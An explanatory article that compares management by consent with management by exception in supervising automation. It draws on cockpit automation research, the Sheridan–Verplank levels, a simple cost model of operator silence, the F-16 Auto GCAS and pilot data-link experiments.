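# Management by consent and management by exception: approving or vetoing what automation does

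## Two ways to share a decision with a machine

Management by consent and management by exception are two ways to supervise an automated system that can choose its own actions. Under management by consent, the automation proposes an action and carries it out only if the operator approves. Under management by exception, the automation carries out its chosen action unless the operator intervenes. The operator is the person responsible for supervising the automation, such as a pilot, an air traffic controller, a driver, a soldier or someone using software.

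An airliner's flight management system, the computer that holds the route, works out where the descent should begin. Under management by consent, the aircraft stays level past that point until a pilot operates a control to start the descent. Under management by exception, it starts down on its own, and a pilot who wants to stay high has to stop it. The pilot has the same authority either way, but consent requires action from a pilot who agrees with the computer, while exception requires it from one who disagrees. If the pilot doesn't notice that there is a decision to make, the aircraft stays level under consent and descends under exception.

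Manufacturers have built aircraft that work by consent and aircraft that work by exception. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA memorandum on cockpit design, reported that the Airbus A320 would not begin a programmed descent from cruise without an enabling action by the pilot. He knew of no earlier aircraft automation that worked by consent. According to *managed modes*, FlyByWire's documentation for a simulated A320, the pilot enables the descent by selecting a lower altitude and pressing the altitude knob. In Boeing's *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual*, by contrast, selecting a lower altitude during the cruise arms the computer, which begins the descent automatically when the aircraft reaches the calculated point.

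The Boeing case arguably mixes the two arrangements. The crew did something earlier, perhaps many minutes before the descent, that could be called consent in advance. But when the aircraft starts down, nobody has to approve anything, and the crew can only stop the descent. Because such mixtures exist, it is better to ask which arrangement governs a particular action at a particular moment, and to be wary of labelling a whole aircraft.

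### Supervisory control and the ten levels

Both arrangements are forms of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in from time to time. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), an account of a workshop for the US National Research Council, explains that the name comes from an analogy with supervising human staff. A supervisor gives general directions, and the staff turn these into detailed actions and report back in summary. The more capable the staff are, the less the supervisor needs to get involved. A person supervising a computer has much the same relation to it.

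Sheridan and Hennessy described the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening where necessary, and learning from the result. Management by consent in effect adds a small instruction before each proposed action. Management by exception leaves the person monitoring, ready to intervene. In their simplest example, an elevator operator sees a passenger coming and pushes the "door open" button while the doors are closing, which is management by exception. In larger systems, they noted, the supervisor cannot be aware of everything at once and might not be able to weigh it all even with complete information. Somebody therefore has to settle in advance which decisions will wait for the person's approval and which will go ahead without it.

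The best-known list of the options is a ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people and computers might jointly control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences & Automation Management* (Reynolds, 2009), a thesis on unmanned aircraft, reproduces the scale. In the list below, the quoted words at levels 5 and 6 come from the scale itself, and the rest is paraphrase.

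1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to implement.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer also suggests one option, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer picks a single action, which the person is free to take or leave.
5. The computer chooses an action and "implements it if human approves".
6. The computer chooses an action and "informs human in plenty of time to stop it".
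7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only on request.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides what to tell the person.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person.

Level 5 is management by consent. Level 6 is management by exception with advance notice, and the time between the notice and the automatic execution is the veto window. The wording for this window changed from "plenty of time" to "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" in the later version of the scale, which Dekker and Woods (1999) adapted from Sheridan's work in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. The earlier wording implies that the operator can manage to stop the machine. The later wording does not, and it probably describes most real systems more accurately.

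Designers have sometimes used the scale as design guidance, and critics have faulted it for guiding them poorly. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, responds that he and Verplank never meant it that way. They wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. The scale serves that purpose well, because it shows a difference between two neighbouring levels that is lost when both are simply called "automated".

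Other researchers made the same distinction under other names. Reynolds reports a five-level scale, proposed by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley in 1987, that runs from manual control to full automation. Her "consensual artificial intelligence" needs the operator's consent before it carries out an action, and her "monitored artificial intelligence" acts automatically unless the operator vetoes. A later scale by Kaber and Endsley has ten levels, as Sheridan and Verplank's does, but defines them differently. Its level 6 is a system that acts if the human consents, while Sheridan and Verplank's level 6 is a veto. It also uses "supervisory control" only for level 9, where the person mainly watches and intervenes if necessary. Comparing studies by level number therefore requires knowing which scale each study used.

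### Billings's definitions

Billings wrote after several accidents had pointed to problems between flight crews and their automation, which in some cases was working exactly as designed. He described a range of roles for the pilot, from direct manual control to autonomous operation. Delegation is between the two, with the pilot giving the autopilot a heading, an altitude or a path for the aircraft to follow. Under management by consent, as he defined it, the automation has goals and operates on its own, but it needs its manager's consent before starting each phase of flight or certain critical procedures. Under management by exception, the automation can perform all the actions that the mission requires and "performs them unless the pilot takes exception".

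Under this definition, the pilot consents to phases and critical procedures, not to every movement of the aircraft. For example, once the simulated A320's descent mode is armed, the aircraft resumes its descent by itself after passing a waypoint with an altitude limit. How many actions one approval covers is therefore a separate design choice. Among systems that work by consent, one may require approval once an hour and another once a minute.

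The definition of management by exception includes no announcement or countdown. For example, a flight management system flies the programmed route, the pilots are supposed to know what comes next, and they change the program when they want something else. Billings observed that pilots do this fairly often, mostly during descent, because air traffic control changes the path it had cleared. Sheridan and Verplank's level 6 is narrower, because the machine gives notice of the particular action. Researchers have used "management by exception" for both a veto over one announced action and a standing power to step in, but only the first comes with a veto window.

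Billings leaned towards consent. He argued that capable automation lets a crew fly for long periods with very little to do, and that even good pilots get tired or lose concentration. Having to give consent keeps them "involved and aware of system intent" and lets them object if the action is wrong at that moment. He suggested that pilots might enable each new phase of flight or change in the aircraft's status. He thought the task had to matter to the flight, and that pilots had to see that it did, because they resent chores whose only purpose is to prove that they are still in the cockpit, and find ways around them. He also expected consent to become more useful as "smart" decision-making systems arrived, since crews would need to watch such systems closely for a long time. He was arguing as a designer, from accidents and experience, and he asked for research on how to stop consent from becoming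 perfunctory.

Pilots of older airliners can switch off the yaw damper, a device that steadies the side-to-side swing of the nose. Billings remarked in an aside that, by strict logic, even this device works by consent. That seems a stretch, because a device that runs until somebody switches it off fits the definition of management by exception much better. If being able to disable a function amounted to consent, very little would count as management by exception.

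### Where the exception principle came from

Management by exception is older than the machines. In *Shop Management*, Taylor (1911), the American engineer known for "scientific management", lamented the business manager "fairly swamped at his desk" by letters and reports, who thinks he should initial each one and believes that this keeps him in close touch with the business. Taylor recommended that an assistant first go over condensed reports and point out every departure from past averages or standards, "both the especially good and especially bad exceptions". The manager can then get a view of the whole in a few minutes and spend his time on broad policy and on judging the important people under him. Taylor (1903) had published an earlier edition of the work, and Dekker and Woods trace parts of the idea to the engineer Henry Towne in 1886.

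According to Dekker and Woods, research on supervisory control brought the principle to the supervision of machines in the mid-1970s. The computer took over the assistant's job of going through the data. They quote the aviation psychologist Earl Wiener, who in 1988 phrased the principle as an instruction to "leave the managers alone" while things go to plan, and to have lower-level managers or computers flag the exceptions.

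Taylor's swamped manager is a fair caricature of consent gone wrong, because a person who must look at everything has no time to think about anything. This objection about attention applies to cockpits and control rooms with little change, but other parts of the analogy fit less well. Taylor still wanted managers to receive a summary covering every element of the business, whereas under Wiener's version of the principle they receive no report of normal conditions. The supervisor of a machine may therefore know less about normal conditions than Taylor wanted a factory manager to know.

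The word "exception" also changed its meaning between Taylor and Billings. For Taylor, an exception was an unusual result in a report on past work. Billings's pilot *takes* exception, or objects, to something the aircraft is doing or is about to do. A manager who learns on Friday of a bad week in the machine shop can put things right on Monday, but a pilot needs to know about a wrong descent in time to correct it.

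### Arrangements that look similar

Some cockpit systems only give advice. When Billings was writing, ground proximity and wind shear alerts warned the crew of a danger but did not fly the escape manoeuvre. Such advice resembles management by consent because nothing happens unless the pilots act. But under consent the pilots only have to approve an action for the automation to carry it out, while a pilot who accepts a ground proximity warning still has to fly the aircraft away from the ground.

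A system that acts and reports afterwards, as at level 7, resembles management by exception in that it goes ahead without asking, but the person hears of an action only once it is complete and so cannot veto it. They can reverse it, if it is reversible, or change the instructions for next time. What Billings called autonomous operation goes further. The A320's flight computers hold the bank angle and the pitch within set limits. The pilot cannot veto a particular intervention, and can exceed the limits only by switching off parts of the system or flying below the speeds and heights at which the protection works.

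Writers on AI often use the phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", sometimes but not always to mean consent and exception respectively. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) calls a typical definition of "human in the loop" practically meaningless because it requires only human input "at some level". It finds that "on the loop" usually means a person could intervene but does not have to. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) notes that a "human in the loop" may be someone whose whole job is to approve a predetermined computer decision, or someone who makes every decision of substance with the computer as an aid. It prefers to distinguish control, which operates before or during an action, from oversight, which mostly reviews the action afterwards or sets policy. By its account, a person who watches and steps in when needed falls somewhere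 between the two.

Neither phrase specifies what the machine does when the person does nothing. It is more useful for a designer to ask, as Wilson and colleagues suggest, whether the machine acts unless halted or requires a positive instruction. The first is management by exception and the second is management by consent. A system's maker should be able to answer that question in a sentence.

### Why a veto is more than a withheld approval

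*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) sets out a method for working out which parties can cause a consequential action in an automated system, and it treats approval and veto as separate powers. Approving means affirming a concrete request, while vetoing means refusing an attempt or blocking a path by which the action would come about. Wu, Wang and Zhang write that a veto "is not the negative form of approval", because both can be in force at once. A request may receive every approval it needs and still be blocked at a later checkpoint, and the earlier approvals remain valid. If a captain approves a descent and then halts it because a controller has just reported traffic below, the halt does not invalidate the approval.

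Wu and colleagues also insist that a veto covers only the path it governs. It leaves open any other route to the same action, such as a maintenance interface, a second command channel or a checkpoint that an attacker has taken over. To prevent the action altogether, a veto has to block every feasible route to it, and the party it restrains must not be able to switch it off. For example, cancelling a file's deletion in one window may not stop a scheduled job from deleting the same file at midnight. A stop button that only records the operator's objection is not a veto under their definition, because nothing downstream has to obey it.

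A requirement for approval can also be bypassed, by a route that never asks for approval. The two powers differ in what the operator must do. Under consent, the operator can block an action by doing nothing, because it cannot proceed without approval. Under exception, the action proceeds unless stopped, so the operator must notice it, judge it, and get a stop command to the right place before execution. A late command is not a full veto. Levelling off halfway down limits a descent, for example, but the aircraft has already left its cruising altitude. Wu and colleagues likewise hold that reversing an action later does not erase the fact that it occurred.

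Their framework only provides definitions and does not describe how well people use either power. To discuss that, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, use a few standard terms.

### Terms for the operator's side

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Reynolds, following Endsley, gives the example of a pilot who sees another aircraft, realises it conflicts with the planned path, and foresees a collision unless one aircraft changes heading. Workload is the demand a task places on the operator's limited attention and time. Performance can suffer when workload is very low or high, and Reynolds warns that designers who aim only to reduce workload often reduce situation awareness too. Vigilance is the ability to keep detecting rare, unpredictable signals over a long watch, such as one wrong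 descent among hundreds of correct ones.

An error of commission is carrying out a wrong action, such as descending into conflicting traffic. An error of omission is failing to carry out a needed action in time, such as flying level past the point where the descent had to start. Both arrangements can produce both errors, since a pilot can approve a bad descent or veto a good one. In human factors, these terms usually describe what the person does, so a pilot who fails to veto a bad descent has made an error of omission. For comparing consent with exception, it is more useful to apply them to what the pilot and the automation do together. The same descent is then an error of commission, because the aircraft carried out a wrong action.

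## What happens when the operator does not respond

A pilot may fail to answer in time because they are busy talking to a controller or still thinking about the message. The system then follows its default on silence, which is to hold back under consent and go ahead under exception. When the pilot does answer in time, the choice of arrangement may not matter, because a pilot who would approve a descent would also let it happen, and one who would refuse it would also stop it. A small model shows how far this is true and which default does less harm.

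### A model of the two defaults

Suppose the automation makes a long series of proposals, and a share p of them is good. The operator judges each proposal in time with probability r. The operator approves a proposal judged in time with probability g if it is good and b if it is bad. (Under management by exception, "approving" means not vetoing the action.) A perfect operator would have r = 1, g = 1 and b = 0. For now, suppose r, g and b are the same under both arrangements.

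Under consent, the automation acts only if the operator judges the proposal in time and approves it. It therefore carries out a good action with probability rg and a bad one with probability rb. Under exception, it acts unless the operator judges the proposal in time and rejects it. The probabilities are then 1 − r(1 − g) for a good action and 1 − r(1 − b) for a bad one. For good actions, the difference between the arrangements is

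1 − r(1 − g) − rg = 1 − r

and putting b in place of g gives the same answer for bad ones. Moving from consent to exception makes the automation more likely to carry out any action, good or bad, by exactly the probability that the operator fails to judge it in time.

Now let M be the cost of missing a good action, which is an error of omission, and H the cost of carrying out a bad one, an error of commission. For each proposal, moving to exception saves (1 − r)pM on average, because fewer good actions go missing, and adds (1 − r)(1 − p)H, because more bad ones get through. So as long as the operator is ever silent, exception costs less when

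pM > (1 − p)H

This condition does not depend on the operator's abilities. A more attentive operator makes the choice of arrangement matter less, but does not change which one is better. That depends on whether the machine should act or hold back in the cases that nobody judges.

In an invented example, 950 of 1,000 proposals are good and 50 are bad (p = 0.95). The operator judges 80% of the proposals in time, approving 98% of the good ones they judge and 30% of the bad ones they judge. Missing a good action counts as a loss of 1 unit.

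| Per 1,000 proposals | Consent | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Good actions missed | 205.2 | 15.2 |
| Bad actions carried out | 12 | 22 |
| Total cost if a bad action costs 50 | 805.2 | 1,115.2 |
| Total cost if a bad action costs 10 | 325.2 | 235.2 |

The operator fails to judge 200 proposals, of which 190 are good and 10 are bad. Consent misses the 190 good actions and exception carries out the 10 bad ones, which accounts for the whole difference between the columns. The two arrangements do equal harm when a bad action is 19 times as harmful as a missed good one. So even a machine that is right 95% of the time should wait for approval if its mistakes do 50 times as much harm as its omissions. If it were right 99% of the time, the break-even ratio would be 99, and exception would do less harm under either weighting in the table.

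Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, applied the same kind of reasoning to the broader question of whether a person or a machine should detect failures. They would assign the job to whichever has the higher expected value, calculated from each one's probabilities of missing a failure and of raising a false alarm, the prior probability of a failure, and the losses from wrong decisions and gains from right ones. They noted that the method could also compare different modes of automation.

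The two defaults fit this scheme as very crude detectors of bad proposals. The default under consent rejects everything, so it catches every bad proposal but raises a false alarm on every good one, for an average loss of pM. The default under exception rejects nothing, for an average loss of (1 − p)H. Comparing the two losses gives the condition above. Neither default uses the machine's information about the particular proposal, which seems wasteful. If the automation can estimate its own chance of being right, it could proceed without a response when that chance is high and wait when it is low. With a loss of 50 for a bad action and 1 for a missed good one, the threshold would be a 98% chance of being right. This only works if the estimates are accurate. A machine that overestimates its chance of being right on its worst proposals would go ahead with exactly those.

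Sheridan and Parasuraman also discussed criteria other than expected value. These matter when one bad action could be catastrophic, because a good average over 1,000 proposals does not help an organisation that would not survive the first bad one.

### Assumptions that can reverse the answer

The model assumes that the operator is equally likely to respond to good and bad proposals. But people tend not to respond when they are busy, and the machine may well be more likely to be wrong at those moments too. Suppose the operator still judges 80% of the good proposals in time but only half of the bad ones. If a bad action carries a loss of 10, the loss is now 280.2 under consent and 340.2 under exception, which reverses the ranking. Good proposals still make up 95% of all proposals but only 88% of the unanswered ones, and the condition should use the 88%.

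Operators may also fail to respond when a good action is worth most. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, a handbook chapter on shifting control between people and machines, quotes the engineer William Rouse's remark that when people most need an aid they will probably "have few resources to devote to interacting with the aid". Inagaki also cites an experiment in which tired participants with several tasks became less likely to switch on automation, even when they were supposed to use it. In such cases M is higher for unanswered proposals than for the rest, which favours management by exception.

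A further assumption is that r, g and b stay the same when the arrangement changes. People may watch less closely when nothing is waiting for them, and they may approve by habit when requests come too often. In the worked example, when a bad action costs 10, exception loses its advantage if the operator's chance of judging in time falls from 80% under consent to less than about 53% under exception. When a bad action costs 50, consent loses its advantage if the operator approves more than about 45% of the bad proposals under consent, up from 30%. Neither change seems far-fetched, so a designer needs to measure how people behave under each arrangement before relying on the simple condition.

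The model also treats an action as either done or missed, and leaves out any harm caused by delay. Under consent, even an approved action has to wait for the operator's answer. Inagaki describes a computer simulation that he and two colleagues ran of an emergency procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear power plant. They compared requiring approval, allowing a time-limited veto, and acting first and informing the operator afterwards. The veto gave the shortest expected time to complete the tasks, and acting first was best for the operator's workload. The operators were simulated, so these results would depend on the reliability and response times the modellers assumed.

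Allowing a veto instead of requiring consent does not always save time, though. Under consent, an operator who answers in three seconds gets the action after three seconds. If the system allows 30 seconds for a veto, as in one experiment with unmanned aircraft, an operator who agrees just as quickly must wait another 27 seconds unless there is a way to confirm early. Also, under consent, silence may only postpone a good action. A request can stay on the screen until somebody deals with it, and an airliner that has stayed level can often descend later at a steeper angle. In such cases M is the harm caused by the delay, which may be small.

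Finally, silence is harder to interpret under exception. In the worked example, the system's log would show about 43 vetoes and 957 actions that nobody stopped. The operator had judged and accepted about 757 of those actions and had not judged the other 200, but the log would not distinguish the two groups. An operator who agrees with everything and one who has left the room would produce the same log, so a manager who takes a low number of vetoes as proof that the automation is working well may be making a serious mistake. Under consent, with one button to approve and another to reject, the log would show about 757 approvals, 43 rejections and 200 unanswered requests, making it clear that the operator had not responded to a fifth of the proposals.

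### When there is no time to ask

A veto window is only useful if it is longer than the time a person needs to respond. In the model, a shorter window means a lower r, and as r approaches zero the default determines nearly every outcome. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in airliners, gives instructions as simple as "climb, climb, climb", and according to Inagaki pilots have five seconds to begin the manoeuvre. Those pilots are trained and only have to follow an instruction, so judging whether a machine is about to make a mistake will usually take longer.

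Inagaki's main example leaves even less time. If an engine fails during take-off, the rule is to stop if the aircraft is below a speed known as V1, and otherwise to continue and make an emergency landing. Pilots know V1 in advance, since it depends on factors such as the aircraft's weight and the length of the runway. But they have only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether it warrants stopping, and pull back the throttles. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.

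Neither consent nor exception works well here. If the computer proposes to stop and waits for approval, the pilot needs about as long to judge the proposal as to make the decision alone, and meanwhile the aircraft keeps accelerating. Not responding therefore has the same effect as deciding to take off, whatever is wrong with the engine. If the computer instead announces that it will stop and allows enough time for a useful veto, the aircraft could pass the speed at which stopping was the right choice before that time runs out. Waiting is less of a problem in the earlier descent example because an aircraft can usually stay safely in level flight until the pilot answers, but it has no safe way to wait while accelerating along a runway.

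Inagaki used a mathematical model that allowed for false alerts, misunderstandings and hesitation to compare the expected losses after an alert. He proved that, under the model's assumptions, the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot. Far below V1, the pilot should have authority. Very close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate because they are unsure whether the engine has failed. At speeds in between, the answer depends on the situation.

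Inagaki also looked for a way to leave the pilot in charge throughout. He found that this would require a different display, because the message "Engine failure" means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, and pilots sometimes get this wrong. He suggested a display that would read "Go" or "Abort". But when he and two colleagues tested the idea in a 1999 experiment, a better display alone did not make decisions as accurate as moving authority between pilot and computer did.

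Inagaki argues that any system at level 6 or above violates the principle, which Billings supported, that a human should always have final authority. He also argues that this principle should sometimes give way, a conclusion many cockpit designers would resist. He is right that a veto gives the operator only nominal authority when there is no time to use it. But it seems too strict to say this of every level 6 system, since an operator with ten minutes to veto can have as much practical control as under consent.

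In other cases there is time to ask but little reason to. In 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded at once to a ground proximity warning by trying to climb, but they forgot to retract the speed brake, which they had extended earlier to descend. Inagaki writes that automatically retracting the brake when the pilots applied full thrust could have prevented the crash. It is hard to think of a situation in which a pilot would want the speed brake and maximum thrust together, so p for this action is close to 1, and a request for approval would only have given the crew one more thing to read during an emergency.

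### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter aircraft are a hard case for management by consent. Pilots sometimes fly working aircraft into the ground because they lose consciousness in a tight turn, become disoriented, or concentrate too hard on a target. The US Air Force Research Laboratory attributes roughly half of all F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths to ground collisions.

Warnings alone did not solve the problem. In April 2013, an F-16 pilot returning to Bagram in Afghanistan at night descended below the minimum safe altitude among mountains hidden by cloud. The U.S. Air Force's accident report found that the aircraft gave low-altitude warnings but the pilot did not act on them in time. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) gives several reasons why warnings can fail. False alarms make pilots trust the warnings less,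 a pilot may misread a warning or make the wrong manoeuvre, and an unconscious pilot cannot respond at all.

Thuloweit explains in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with stored terrain data. As soon as the predicted path touches the terrain, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, or five times the force of gravity, until the aircraft is clear, then returns control to the pilot. Inagaki places the system at level 6 because it warns the pilot first, does not intervene if the pilot pulls up hard, and takes over if the pilot does nothing.

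*Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a journalist's account of flying with the system during its 1998 tests, describes the veto window, the time in which the pilot could stop an automatic pull-up. Two arrowheads normally appeared on the pilot's display five seconds before the pull-up and moved towards each other until their points met. For one low-level run, the test pilot removed the arrowheads because they were distracting. The system could still take over, but the pilot no longer had advance notice and so had no veto window.

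In terms of the model, the argument for management by exception is overwhelming when the pilot is unconscious. Then r is zero, so a system that waited for approval would never pull up, and M is the loss of a pilot and an aircraft. But unnecessary pull-ups can interfere with a mission or put the aircraft in danger, and pilots who find the system a nuisance can turn it off. The designers therefore gave it three requirements, which Lyons and colleagues list in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions ranks last, and the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes an effort to build open-source versions, explains that the system does nothing if it cannot verify its sensor data or be sure that the danger is real.

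To find out what pilots would count as a nuisance, the developers had them fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. In the 1998 tests, pilots typically pulled up about 1.5 seconds before they would have hit the ground. The system acts between the point where an automatic pull-up stops being a nuisance and the last point where it can still succeed. Lyons and colleagues call this interval the "nuisance budget".

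This timing largely resolves the ambiguity of a pilot's silence. Ten seconds before impact, a silent pilot may be in full control and about to turn. By the time Auto GCAS takes over, an attentive pilot would almost certainly have pulled up, so silence is strong evidence that something is wrong. In the model, p among the unanswered cases is close to 1, even though most flights towards a hillside end with the pilot turning away in time. Few other automated systems can wait this long, because few have such a well-defined last moment to act or can act so quickly.

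The developers also had to decide how much of a veto to allow once the pull-up had begun. Pilots insisted on final authority, so the early test version let them override the autopilot at any time. But the test director, Mark Skoog, reported that an override lasting 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude. The team then blocked the pilot's roll and yaw inputs during the manoeuvre. Pilots could still pull up harder, and could cancel the manoeuvre by pressing a switch on the control stick or pushing the stick with a force of 19 pounds. This seems a good trade when the pilot may be confused, because it prevents accidental overrides but still allows a deliberate veto.

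In May 2016, the system saved a student pilot who could not have approved a recovery or responded to a warning, because he had passed out in a turn of more than 8 g over the southwestern United States. Shapiro recounts in *Point of Recovery* that the instructor repeatedly called "recover" over the radio as the F-16 fell from above three miles to under 4,400 feet. The student was less than four seconds from impact when the aircraft rolled upright and climbed. He told Thuloweit that he woke to the instructor's voice, was confused for a second, and started to pull up. By then the automatic recovery had already begun.

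Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. The head of the company's Israeli division gave the same figures as a minimum in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The FAA VAIL Project reports that no F-16 with the system had flown into the ground under control in more than eight years. Much of this record comes from the system's maker and its main customer, and nobody can be certain that all 13 pilots would have died. Still, the air force lost four or five aircraft a year in such accidents in the 1990s, so more than eight years without one in the equipped F-16s is good evidence that the system works.

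There is less evidence on how the system changes pilots' behaviour. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe it will always save them may fly more aggressively, and might use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground they can go. The designers had assumed that pilots would fly as they had before. The system can also fail in flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that an F-16 that crashed in South Korea had a partial power failure 11 seconds after take-off, and that Auto GCAS was among the systems that failed within the next half minute. A pilot in that position has to notice that the system will no longer recover the aircraft if the pilot does not respond.

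## Whether approving keeps the operator informed

Billings's argument that consent keeps pilots involved and aware has three premises, though he did not set them out as a list:

1. A request for approval makes the operator look at what the automation proposes.
2. By looking, the operator finds out what the automation will do.
3. An operator who knows what the automation will do can recognise a bad proposal and refuse it.

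Each premise can fail by itself. A pilot may press the button without reading the request. A pilot who reads it carefully may still not learn everything the automation will do, because the request shows only part of it. A pilot who knows exactly what the automation will do may not realise the action is wrong, for example because they have lost track of the aircraft's altitude.

Billings wrote of consent that "it must be informed consent" and should not become perfunctory. Approval is perfunctory when the operator gives it out of habit, which may become more likely as requests multiply. Approval is uninformed when the operator does not know what they are agreeing to, which can happen even to a conscientious pilot. Urging pilots to take more care might reduce perfunctory approval, but it does little for a pilot whose display omits the information that matters.

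### Thirty pilots and eight descents

Air traffic controllers issue clearances, which authorise a pilot to fly a particular route, altitude or speed. Traditionally they do this by voice. With data link, the controller sends the clearance as a digital message, and some systems can load it straight into the aircraft's computers once the pilot accepts it. This saves typing and avoids mishearing, but it also lets a pilot approve a change to the flight without having entered any of it.

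Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well pilots make such decisions. They asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to a series of clearances. Each descent contained a different conflict, so there was always something the pilot should have refused or corrected. The researchers examined the effects of time pressure and display design, and analysed what the pilots said and did.

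Some of the conflicts were in the clearance itself, and others were in how the automation carried it out. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, call these goal conflicts and implementation conflicts and divide them further. The table gives an example of each type, though not all the examples come from the experiment.

| Type of conflict | Example |
|---|---|
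| Goal: the clearance breaks a rule or another constraint on the flight | A controller asks for a speed above the legal limit at that altitude |
| Goal: the clearance is impossible in the aircraft's current state | A controller tells the crew to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft |
| Implementation: the automation does less than the pilot expects | The computer loads a new route without the departure procedure that belongs to it |
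| Implementation: the automation does more than the pilot expects | A change of runway also deletes altitude restrictions |
| Implementation: the automation does the task in an unexpected way | A pilot enters a descent angle and the autopilot flies a rate of descent |

The last example led to a fatal crash. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), a paper for the US Air Force's Air University, describes an Airbus A320 crew approaching Strasbourg in January 1992. The crew tried to program a descent angle of 3.0 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that treated the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft hit the ground several miles short of the runway.

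In the experiment, pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop wrong actions. They did particularly badly with implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss those in which the automation did more than they expected.

The pilots were qualified and knew the aircraft, so inexperience with the equipment is not a good explanation. Unlike ordinary flying, the experiment had a conflict in every descent. If the pilots came to expect one, they probably checked more carefully than usual, although the absence of real danger may have had the opposite effect. Olson and Sarter also studied only management by consent, so their results do not show that pilots would do better with a veto. A pilot who approves a runway change without noticing the deleted restrictions would have no obvious reason to notice them if the computer made the same change unasked.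 But the results are strong evidence against the idea that having to approve an action is enough to keep a pilot informed about it.

Olson's doctoral dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), appears to report the same experiment. His Air University paper takes its main findings about data link from the dissertation. Both add useful detail, but they should not count as independent confirmations.

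### Why pilots miss what they do not expect

Olson's explanation starts with how pilots monitor a highly automated aircraft. Citing research by Sarter and Woods, he writes that pilots have moved away from a general scan of the instruments and now tend to check the indications that should change if the automation is doing what they expect.

Checking only for the expected change is an efficient way to notice that it did not happen. If the computer has failed to accept a new altitude, the old one is still displayed where the pilot looks. But if the computer has accepted the new altitude and also changed something else, the check succeeds and the pilot has no reason to look further.

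Pilots do not always catch omissions either. AIN's *Pilot errors prompt FAA alert CPDLC procedures* (2023) reports on a safety alert from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to crews who receive clearances by data link. After certain messages that change part of the route, the crew must enter the departure procedure by hand, and again each time a revised message arrives. The FAA reminded crews to make sure that every part of the clearance was in the flight management system before departure. A crew can find this error by comparing the clearance with the loaded route item by item, because the clearance lists what should be there, though not what the computer might delete.

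Even a careful pilot can miss such a deletion when the runway changes. Suppose an aircraft is descending towards the left-hand of two parallel runways, and the controller has told the crew to cross one waypoint at 10,000 feet and the next at 7,000. The crew has entered both restrictions in the flight management computer. The controller then assigns the right-hand runway. The pilot selects it, checks that it is the correct one and approves the change.

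On the Boeing 757 and many other Boeing aircraft, according to Olson, the computer then deletes the altitude restrictions as well. The designers had to choose one behaviour for every runway change, because the computer has no information about whether the pilot wants to keep the restrictions and no way to ask. They chose deletion because a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction, which would make the old altitudes wrong. But when the new runway is parallel to the old one, the restrictions should stay. The controller still expects the aircraft to cross the waypoints at 10,000 and 7,000 feet, and the computer is no longer aiming for those altitudes.

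The pilot in this example correctly judged the visible part of the proposal, but looking at it did not reveal everything the automation would do. Olson reports that pilots often do not expect the deletion, so they do not check for it or detect it.

The information is usually available somewhere, but the flight management computer can show only a small part of its data at a time, a limitation researchers call the keyhole property. The pilot has to think to check for the deleted restrictions and remember which page to open. In one case from Olson's dissertation research, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened a page with the information they needed still missed the error. Olson blames the layout, which was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

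That figure also implies that about three-quarters of those who opened the page found the error, so getting pilots to the right page might prevent many mistakes. The figure may overstate the benefit, though, because pilots who went to the page on their own may already have suspected something.

Olson's dissertation distinguishes this expectation-driven checking from data-driven detection, in which a signal such as a flashing message draws the pilot's attention to something they were not looking for. Data-driven detection could reveal what the pilot did not expect, but only if the automation gives a noticeable signal. The automation in the experiment did not give effective feedback about its goals and actions, so pilots had to predict a side effect to find it.

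A pilot who notices the deletion still wants the new runway, so the right response is to approve the change and put the altitude restrictions back. A simple choice between "accept" and "reject" does not allow this. Olson cites a survey that he and Sarter conducted among pilots of highly automated aircraft, in which more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding automation concerned reprogramming it, while taking manual control caused far fewer difficulties. A pilot who is short of time may therefore accept a proposal that they know to be partly wrong.

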